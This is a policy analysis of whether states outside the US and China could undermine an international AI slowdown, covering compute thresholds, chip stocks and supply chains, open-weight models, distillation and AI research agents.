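Economic models don't settle whether researchers could make up for a shortage of computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data from AI companies. In the first, researchers can easily make up for a shortage. In the second, which assumes that useful experiments have to be as large as frontier models, they can hardly do so at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that returns to research will be lower if computing stops growing than they were while it grew. But it lists ways around the shortage, such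 as predicting more from small experiments or switching to methods that need less computing.

Better data is harder to contain than better algorithms. A holdout can copy a dataset without repeating the experiments that produced it. In Epoch AI's review, Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured progress, partly because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Developers now filter their data carefully and use strong models to write more of it. In one early case of distillation, a smaller model kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities with 3 per cent of the original's training compute. So dependence on scale is a good reason to expect an r near the lower end of the range for a state with a few thousand chips, but not to expect the threshold to stop eroding.

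### What a count of training FLOP misses

Reinforcement learning after pre-training can add a lot of capability for relatively little computing. In Epoch AI's review, early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with roughly ten times the computing. The MIRI draft counts this training and caps it for older models, but a fixed cap of 10²³ operations allows more capability as the methods improve. Reinforcement learning is also awkward to monitor, because the model spends much of the run producing attempts at problems, which looks like ordinary use.

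A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing rules, found that every compute threshold applied to training and none to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both by adding weighted logarithms of the two amounts. But a regulator can't know in advance how long every user will run a model.

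Peter Barnett of MIRI argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference, it may be possible only on large clusters that the coalition already monitors. This works among members, but nobody would be monitoring large clusters in a holdout state. Ordinary use takes far less computing. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, and the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory. Once a dangerous model exists, a cluster within the limit could probably run it, which is why Barnett wants restrictions to begin before anyone trains one.

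Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites, each below the limit. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would treat chips with fast connections as a single cluster and limit memory as well as speed. Barnett notes that companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient ways to train across distant sites. Possible responses include smaller permitted clusters, checks on suspicious data traffic and ordinary intelligence work. A holdout government has no domestic inspectors to avoid, so it would need distributed training mainly to hide from foreign intelligence or to combine data centres that are too small on their own.

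### Lower thresholds and limits on research

The coalition could respond to better algorithms by lowering the thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of its technical body could do this immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. To keep banning the same models, the coalition would have to lower the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² in about four years at r = 3, or in two years at r = 10.

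By then the ban would apply at the level where monitoring begins now, and 16 unmonitored chips would be too many. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight, although they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. If the computing needed for a dangerous model kept falling, home computers would eventually be powerful enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either cover more computing over time or cover a great deal from the start.

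Lowering the threshold would bind only the coalition's members. Suppose the coalition tolerated 1,000 H100s in a holdout state because a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP seemed harmless. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year (r = 3), those chips could do after three years what would have taken 27,000 at the start, and the holdout would keep them even if the coalition lowered the threshold. The coalition would have to base the holdout's allowance on the algorithms it expected several years later, or be ready to take chips away.

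Capability tests could cover some of what a FLOP count misses. *Beyond Training* cites supporters of thresholds who accept that regulators also need such tests. A holdout state is unlikely to submit its models for testing, but the coalition could test any that the state published or sold access to.

The remaining option is to reduce r itself. The MIRI draft would ban capability research and allow only approved techniques in training runs above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop progress through better algorithms. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits of this kind. Inspectors could interview the leading researchers, but this would be undermined if those researchers emigrated or AI systems took over their work.

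These limits wouldn't stop a holdout's own researchers, but the holdout would have to find most new methods itself. If that reduced r from 10 to 3, it would take 5.7 years instead of 2.7 before the example model could be trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

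## Which non-frontier states have the means?

A non-frontier state would need chips, experienced researchers and money to train a dangerous model. Several states have the money, and a few have the researchers. But even the nine strongest candidates rely on imported AI chips, so how capable a model one of them could train would depend largely on how many chips it had bought before the coalition stopped selling them.

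### Computing outside the two powers

About 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, as of October 2026, 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising. The United States received 78 per cent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same figures. China has 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow.

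Epoch AI can work mainly from customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, and most then cross a border to reach a data centre. This method counts chips that buyers don't announce, although smuggling can leave some recorded in the wrong country. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 18 per cent of that would be about three million. The dangerous model in the earlier example needed 160,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days.

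An older method is to count known clusters. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of known cluster performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, with marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. Such counts depend on what owners disclose, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Neither method shows who controls the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Some of that computing is outside the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many customers use clusters remotely, so a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory, and point out that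 neither gives its government control. So a state's share of the three million chips is an upper limit on what it could use without taking over someone else's property.

Training is even more concentrated. The two powers account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in the database that Poleg charts, as of August 2026. The distribution of chips may not change much by 2031. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's computing power that year, and that all other countries outside the two powers will together have about 11 per cent.

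### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates has the largest plans of any non-frontier state. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts by December 2025. At the same power per chip, the finished Abu Dhabi campus could run about 2.5 million.

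The Emirates also build quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre there takes 22 months from approval to first operation, the shortest time in the ten countries it compares, partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. The estimate does not account for the war with Iran, which has publicly threatened OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site. If the war were prolonged, the Emirates would fall from first to sixth in the paper's ranking of places to build.

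Emirati companies will own only part of this hardware. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42, the main Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so each allotment is equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100s. In theory, either company could complete the example training run in about five and a half months. The Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf could become the third major centre of AI computing, but one tied commercially and technically to American firms.

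Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published its Falcon models since 2023, and a university there released a reasoning model, K2 Think, in 2025. Neither put the Emirates at the frontier, and the university built K2 Think on a Chinese open-weight model.

Saudi Arabia has similar advantages but started later. According to Egan, its 2025 agreements with American companies covered more than $80 billion of investment in both directions. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, whose best-known model, ALLaM, specialises in Arabic. *AI Oases* reports that Humain's first order was for 18,000 Nvidia chips. Both states could pay for a frontier-sized cluster, but they would have to recruit many of its staff from abroad.

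### States with developers of their own

The other seven candidates have stronger research communities and, with some exceptions, fewer chips. None has built a model at the frontier. It's hard to say how many months behind they are, partly because many of their developers specialise in small models or particular languages. The 18-month lag in the catch-up examples was an assumption, and some of these states may well be further behind. A national developer mainly gives a state people who have trained large models, since anyone can download an open-weight model only months behind the frontier.

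The French company Mistral said it trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which are about as fast as H100s. A cluster that size passes 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold of the MIRI ban, in about ten days, so France already has a company that could break the ban if it refused to comply. Reaching the frontier would be harder, since CEPA places Mistral in the middle tier at best. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. France and the Emirates have announced a campus of over a gigawatt, costing €30–50 billion, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt projects to match, at best, what the leading companies built years earlier. They estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one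 Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

South Korea's developers are more productive than its data centres would suggest. Brookings cites a government count of eight notable Korean models in 2025 and four more in the first half of 2026. The 2025 count was 59 for the United States and 35 for China. The Korean models aren't as good as the best American and Chinese ones. The government funds part of the work, and domestic consortia compete for its support. Using public sources, Phillips-Robins and colleagues could not identify any major AI cluster operating in South Korea as of June 2026, and they put construction time there at 40 months. But Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to Korean companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. If they all arrive, South Korea will have one of the largest domestically owned stocks of chips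 outside the United States and China.

Japan's main project is Noetra, which has 44 investors, including the bank MUFG, and plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If each chip is about four times as fast as an H100, the cluster would give its Japanese owners the equivalent of roughly 110,000 H100s. Noetra is currently building models for robots and factories, not trying to reach the frontier, though the same chips could train a general model. Sakana's strongest system, as noted above, depends on American models. New data centres around Tokyo wait more than five years for a grid connection.

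The United Kingdom has more frontier experience than any other candidate, but most of it is at Google DeepMind, whose London researchers work on Google's models with Google's computing. No independent British company has a general-purpose model near the frontier. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and in 2025 the government promised to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Foreign companies own or run much of the other computing capacity being built. A typical project takes 34 months, and longer where the grid is congested.

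Canada's leading developer, Cohere, sells models to businesses. It designed its Command A model to run on two chips, which shows how far its market is from the frontier. The federal government set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024. Canada also has cheap electricity and a cool climate, and it ranks near the top of the Carnegie list of places to build. Its economy is so closely tied to the US economy that Canada is among the least likely holdouts considered here.

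India has far more engineers than the others. By late 2025 its national programme, with a budget of just over $1 billion, offered subsidised access to about 38,000 chips, which private companies own and rent out. The government chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, to build a national model, and Sarvam has concentrated on Indian languages. Data centre construction is slow. The American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data centre, whereas the first phase of Abilene took 13 months.

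Israel is the smallest of the nine. Its best-known language-model developer, AI21 Labs, makes the Jamba models, which are well short of the frontier. The country matters more for its engineers, who design much of Nvidia's networking hardware. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has an office in Tel Aviv. But Israel has few large clusters, and many of its best people work for foreign employers.

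### Could they reach the frontier together?

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that mid-sized economies could build frontier models by pooling their resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo that November, and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio is a co-author. (Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum is not the Abecassis who worked on MIRI's draft treaty.) According to the memo, running a model costs more as more people use it, but training it costs the same however many countries share the bill. A partnership could therefore afford to train a model that no member could afford alone, and could bring leading researchers together at a few central sites.

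As evidence that the people exist, Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. The figure exaggerates how many of them are available. It is based on Google Scholar's ranking for machine learning, and it counts a Canadian who has spent 20 years at Google in California as a potential recruit. Citations also favour people who wrote influential papers long ago over those who know how to manage today's largest training runs. Leading researchers are hard to hire even with plenty of money and chips. The memo's own example is Meta, which apparently struggled to reach the frontier because it had too few of them.

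Abecassis and colleagues count 79,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in the G7 countries other than the United States, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These figures come from the database of known clusters and add up to less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total, so the partners probably have much more. Abecassis and colleagues still concede that "significantly more investments are probably required" to keep up as the frontier advances. They also assume that the partners can keep buying American chips.

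Costs have risen quickly since they wrote. They projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion by 2028, and that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion by 2028. But a frontier developer also pays for many experiments, several training runs and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). It has committed to spend about $448 billion before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Anthropic's customers cover a large part of this spending, since computing took 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). A new partnership would have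 few customers at first and would need taxpayers to make up the difference.

European plans are much smaller. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion from investors. The total, about $35 billion, is less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five such sites, each with over 100,000 chips, by 2027. Bidding is only now under way and construction takes two to three and a half years, so few are likely to open before 2029. Brookings estimates that even a narrower joint effort on industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions.

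So the partnership couldn't keep up with the frontier at present levels of funding, but catching up with a frozen frontier would be far cheaper. In the catch-up examples, an outsider with 4 per cent of the leader's research computing took two to three years to close an 18-month gap. Four per cent of Anthropic's entire computing bill is $1.6 billion a year, which any of the nine could afford alone. A slowdown therefore makes the frontier cheaper to reach and gives outsiders more reason to try. Lack of money wouldn't stop them, so the coalition would have to rely on controlling chips.

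### How AI chips are made

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and for most of them only one to three companies meet the required standard. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing, and Google and Amazon design most of the rest. TSMC makes nearly all these chips by printing billions of transistors onto silicon wafers. To print the finest patterns, it needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells.

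The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in one package. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats wafers, packaging and memory as the three critical components. Japanese and European companies provide many of the materials, optics and measuring tools used in production.

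China's experience suggests that a smaller state would need many years to replace all this. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. None of the nine candidates has China's money or range of manufacturers, so a holdout would have to rely on the chips it already had.

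### A stock that can't be renewed

Data-centre owners replace their servers every three to six years. A holdout that had 100,000 chips when the coalition cut it off and lost a fifth of them each year would have about 51,000 left after three years and 33,000 after five. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones earn more, so a government with no alternative could probably keep its chips running longer by taking parts from broken servers and accepting higher electricity bills.

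The gap between the holdout and everyone who can still buy chips would widen much faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that world AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so over 60 per cent of it was less than a year old. A state whose stock grew at that pace would have the equivalent of 1.8 million of its original chips after three years, about 34 times what the holdout would have left. The capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better at running them. An old stock would therefore particularly handicap a state that wanted AI systems to do its research.

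Better algorithms could more than make up for chips wearing out. Even if the holdout's researchers only halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, its remaining 51,000 chips could do after three years what 410,000 could have done at the start. If a fifth of its chips wear out each year, the holdout still makes progress as long as its algorithms become more than 25 per cent more efficient annually. A cut-off keeps a state with a few thousand chips weak for a long time but does much less to hold back one that already has 100,000, so the coalition would gain most by stopping sales before large stocks build up.

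### Which suppliers could undo a slowdown?

A supplier state could do great damage with a small share of the world's chips. The 160,000 H100s in the example are under 1 per cent of the total. But a supplier that stopped cooperating could make new chips only until its other inputs ran out, since every step in the supply chain is necessary.

Taiwan could do the most harm to a slowdown, and do it soonest. TSMC already makes and packages chips, so it could fill a holdout's order on its existing production lines if it had a design and enough memory. It would still need spare parts and service from ASML, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

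Of the nine candidates, South Korea comes closest to having a complete chip supply chain, and it is the only one that might supply itself for a time. It makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung also runs advanced factories that could produce processors, though its share of that business is much smaller than TSMC's. If Seoul stayed out of a slowdown, the coalition would face a state with its own developers, possibly a quarter of a million Nvidia chips, and some ability to replace those chips. South Korea's membership therefore matters more than that of the richer Gulf states.

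The Netherlands and Japan could help a holdout only slowly. A lithography machine is useless without a chip factory, and even an experienced company takes years to build a factory and get it working well. Japan's Rapidus is trying to start advanced production, but in September 2026 Brookings still listed it among the ventures to support "where technically and commercially realistic".

The United States already has some leverage over these suppliers. Its export rules cover certain equipment made abroad with American technology, and Japan, South Korea and the European Union have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply-chain security with 24 signatories. Neither the rules nor the initiative commits a supplier to a limit on AI development. China's promise would matter too, because Huawei could sell chips equivalent to a few per cent of Nvidia's output without any help from TSMC's usual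 customers, and that would be a great many chips for one small country.

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Chips" covers stocks and firm plans, whoever owns them. "Independence" means the ability to keep making or obtaining AI chips if the coalition stopped selling them.

| State | Chips | Talent | Money | Independence from coalition suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | High, largely for American firms | Medium, much of it from abroad | Very high | None |
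| Saudi Arabia | Medium and growing | Low | Very high | None |
| France | Medium, more planned | High | Medium | Very low |
| South Korea | Low in operation, high if orders arrive | High | High | Partial: makes memory and processors, imports lithography machines |
| Japan | Medium, more planned | Medium | High | Low: makes materials and equipment, few advanced processors |
| United Kingdom | Low to medium | Very high, much of it at Google | Medium | Very low |
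| Canada | Low to medium | High | Medium | Very low |
| India | Medium | High, with little frontier experience | Medium | Very low |
| Israel | Low | High for its size | Low to medium | Very low: designs networking hardware, makes no AI processors |

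## What could a state do with published model weights?

A state with few chips can skip the most compute-intensive stage of training by downloading a model someone else has trained. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it published in January 2026. A state with 1,000 H100s would need about five and a half months to repeat that run, and longer if anything went wrong. Downloading the model costs almost nothing and takes a few hours on a fast connection. The MIRI draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a holdout can already download a model that coalition members would be barred from training.

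### What a download includes

A company that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse requests, close accounts and watch for misuse, but not once a government runs the model on its own machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Its successor, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A state that stayed out of the slowdown could do that kind of damage without training a model of its own.

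A state would still need enough chips to run the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the company's strongest model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in an 8-bit format. The parameters take up about 2.8 terabytes, so a state would need at least 35 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, a design with many subnetworks of which only a few work on each word, so it takes little computing for its size. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the computing per word depends on the active parameters, but all the others have to stay in memory too.

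The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could hold the one-terabyte models Barnett had in mind, but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, even with its weights stored at half the precision. The limit on unmonitored clusters therefore gives more protection against the largest open models than Barnett's figure implied, but little against smaller ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models' performance within a year.

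Serving a whole country takes far more hardware. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that even Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

A download also lacks most of what a developer needs to make the next model. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, attributes K3's quality to work on data, algorithms, architecture, tools and environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Of these, the weights reveal only the architecture. Moonshot also published a technical document, but a description of a method is less useful than the data and software behind it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training on feedback from live users. A state with a copied model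 and few users would have little such feedback to train on.

### How far open models are behind

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

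The lag grows every day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag at release has not narrowed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on 16 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the slightly older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

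Open models also fall further behind closed ones on questions their developers can't have seen. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index in October so that 60 per cent of it used private questions or answers, the leading closed model's advantage over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Three months is therefore probably too low an estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work.

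All these comparisons use closed models that customers can buy. The leading companies also have stronger, unreleased models, and as Raschka notes, they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A pause would freeze those models too. The gap between the best downloadable model and the best unreleased one is therefore larger than any of the published figures, though outsiders can't measure how much larger.

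### How much further training adds

A state could try to close some of the gap by training a downloaded model further. The clearest evidence of how much this can achieve is Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", most of it for reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. Moonshot didn't repeat the initial training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

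The K3 and K3.1 Pro weights came out about 100 days apart. By Raschka's measure, K3 matched the closed models of late April and K3.1 Pro matched those of early September. The extra training was therefore equivalent to a little over four months of frontier progress. But independent test results in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) show that the improvement was very uneven.

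| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 13% | 67% |
| Hacking (CyberGym-E2E-AA) | 58% | 95% |
| Work in business software (AutomationBench-AA) | 58% | 73% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 47% | 52% |
| Physics research problems (CritPt) | 23% | 25% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 59% | 61% |

The large gains were in work that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning. Knowledge and scientific reasoning hardly improved. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38 per cent on scientific tasks in a terminal, against 63 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The Korean summary reports a similar gap in rebuilding entire programs, with 31.5 per cent for K3.1 Pro and 65 per cent for the best closed model.

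Two cases from 2025 suggest smaller gains. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scored about three points higher on Epoch AI's capability index than GLM-4.6, released three months earlier, although Epoch AI estimates that both used the same amount of training compute. DeepSeek gained about four points between the May version of R1 and V3.2 in December, with roughly 5 per cent more compute. Epoch AI equates eight points with about four months of progress at the frontier, so each gain amounts to around two months. But the margins of error are wider than the gains, so both estimates are uncertain.

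This evidence suggests that a round of further training by the original developer is worth roughly two to four months. An outsider would probably gain less, at least at first, because it lacks the developer's practice tasks and unpublished intermediate versions of the model. *What Broke & Why* warns that mixture-of-experts models break a standard reinforcement-learning method and are less stable to train than simpler models, so inexperienced staff could waste a lot of computing power on them.

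Further training also needs more memory than running the model. Ordinary methods store about 16 bytes for each parameter, so K3.1 Pro would need about 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s. Other methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added weights, and a state could also start from a smaller model. France's Mistral, with its 3,000 H200s, could train all of K3.1 Pro's weights today.

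A capable outsider might thus bring the last published model up to the level of the best closed model on sale at the time within a year or two. The improved model would probably be better than the closed one at coding and hacking and worse at science. It would still fall short of the companies' unreleased models, and each further round of training is likely to add less, since the tasks that are easiest to check get used up first.

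### Learning from closed models

Distillation lets a state learn from models it can query but can't download. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models.

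In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). One US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave. The Kimi results fit the second view slightly better, since Moonshot's biggest gains came in tasks a model can practise without copying another model, but Moonshot may well have used other companies' models to write or grade some of those tasks.

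However much distillation contributes, it stops helping once the weaker model matches the stronger one. While companies are racing, they keep replacing the stronger model with a better one, so the copying can continue indefinitely, but a pause would bring it to an end.

An outsider could still close any remaining gap by training its own model on the answers of the closed models on sale. The coalition could slow this by watching for suspicious accounts or refusing to sell its best models to holdouts, but it couldn't do either for open weights. A state that has the weights can ask the model as many questions as its chips allow and see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which makes this kind of training more efficient. But the new model would only match the one the state already has, so the main reason to train it would be to get a smaller version that runs on fewer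 chips.

### Could open models replace missing researchers?

Several of the states with the most chips, notably the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have few people who know how to train a large model. An open model could do some of the training work as an agent, that is, an AI system that uses a computer to carry out long tasks by itself.

Moonshot gives an example close to research. K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human body and improved its controller over 167 assignments by studying the results and diagnosing faults. The simulated person at first collapsed within seconds but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. When one approach to the arm movements failed, K3.1 Pro ran tests to find out why instead of making more small adjustments. Moonshot chose this example to advertise the model, so it shows K3.1 Pro at its best. The model's low scores on scientific tasks suggest that it would replace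 engineers who run and repair experiments more easily than senior researchers who decide which experiments are worth running.

Running such agents takes few chips. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 104 billion active parameters, and generating a token (a word or part of one) takes about two operations per active parameter. Suppose a state runs K3.1 Pro on 64 H100s, enough to hold the model and leave some memory for the agents' work in progress. If the chips perform useful operations at a tenth of their top speed, they would generate about 30,000 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* measured the model's speed for a single user at 77 tokens a second, so the 64 chips could support about 400 agents working at once, day and night. The real number could easily be half or double that, depending mostly on how much each agent has to keep in memory.

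The agents would then need chips for their experiments. If a state with 1,000 H100s used a quarter of them to run agents, nearly 1,600 agents would share the other 750, or about half a chip each. They could take turns on small experiments, but the most valuable innovations have tended to need large ones. Automated researchers would solve the staffing problem of a rich state with a large data centre, but in a state short of chips they would mostly produce ideas faster than it could test them.

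Better models could change this. An agent that could judge well which experiments to skip would save computing as well as labour. The best open model at the start of a pause would therefore determine how good every holdout's automated researchers were, and a model released only a few months later might be much more useful for research than its scores on general tests suggest.

### If publication stops, or carries on

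Nobody can recall a published model. If the coalition ends publication when the slowdown begins, the last release becomes a permanent starting point for everyone, including states that had never trained a model. These states could improve it, but the coalition's open developers would release nothing further. If its research is weak and diffusion is fairly fast, as in the earlier example, a state that began three months behind would still need about 19 months to reach the frozen frontier.

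If companies keep publishing weights, the effect depends on the kind of slowdown. In a full pause, they could only publish models they had already trained, but one such release could immediately close most of the remaining gap. In a looser slowdown, outsiders would receive a new model every few months and stay only a short time behind the coalition without doing any training. Limits on their chips would then affect how many copies they could run and how well they could continue development on their own, but would hardly affect how capable their models were.

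China would largely decide which of these happens. Nearly all the leading open models come from Chinese companies, with Ergo the main recent exception. That makes the problem easier in one respect, because China, as a participant in the agreement, could order its companies to stop publishing, and Mistral and other publishers outside the agreement are well behind. But publication is worth more to Chinese companies than to American ones. Krywko points out that open weights let Moonshot spread K3 much further than its own limited computing would allow, because other companies can run the model on theirs. China would be giving up a commercial advantage that the United States doesn't have, and could reasonably ask for something in return, perhaps access to chips.

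AI 2040 recommends against publishing frontier weights, although its plan would make almost everything else public. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, so that outsiders can check their work. The group gives two main reasons for withholding the weights. First, covert projects could use them to race ahead quickly, because the group's default forecast puts only two months between AI that outperforms the best human experts and superintelligence. Second, anyone can easily remove the safeguards from an open model, which might let terrorists use it to design biological weapons.

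The plan allows for leaks of things other than weights. The group roughly estimates that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would reach outsiders under its preferred form of openness. An outsider with the algorithms but not the weights would still need chips and data to train a model, so the policy relies mainly on chip controls. It makes sense if the coalition tracks nearly all large clusters, but would be risky if a state such as South Korea stayed out with a quarter of a million chips.

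Developers could instead publish models with the most dangerous knowledge removed. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing hacking data lowered the score on the company's own test of writing attacks from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model still scored 95 per cent on the independent hacking test, far above K3. General programming skill seems to make up for much of what Moonshot removed, and a state could train the rest back in.

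There is a serious case for continuing to publish model weights. Open models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones for many routine tasks, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They also free other countries from depending on a few American companies that could cut them off. If a slowdown ended publication, many governments would see two powers keeping the best technology for themselves, and some might respond by building their own. Outside researchers would also lose models whose inner workings they can study.

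Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence partners that it is no longer possible to limit AI's offensive cyber skills to well-meaning users. That is a good reason to improve defences now, but a weak reason to publish stronger models later. Today's open models can attack software, but they are poor at the scientific work a holdout would need to pass the frontier.

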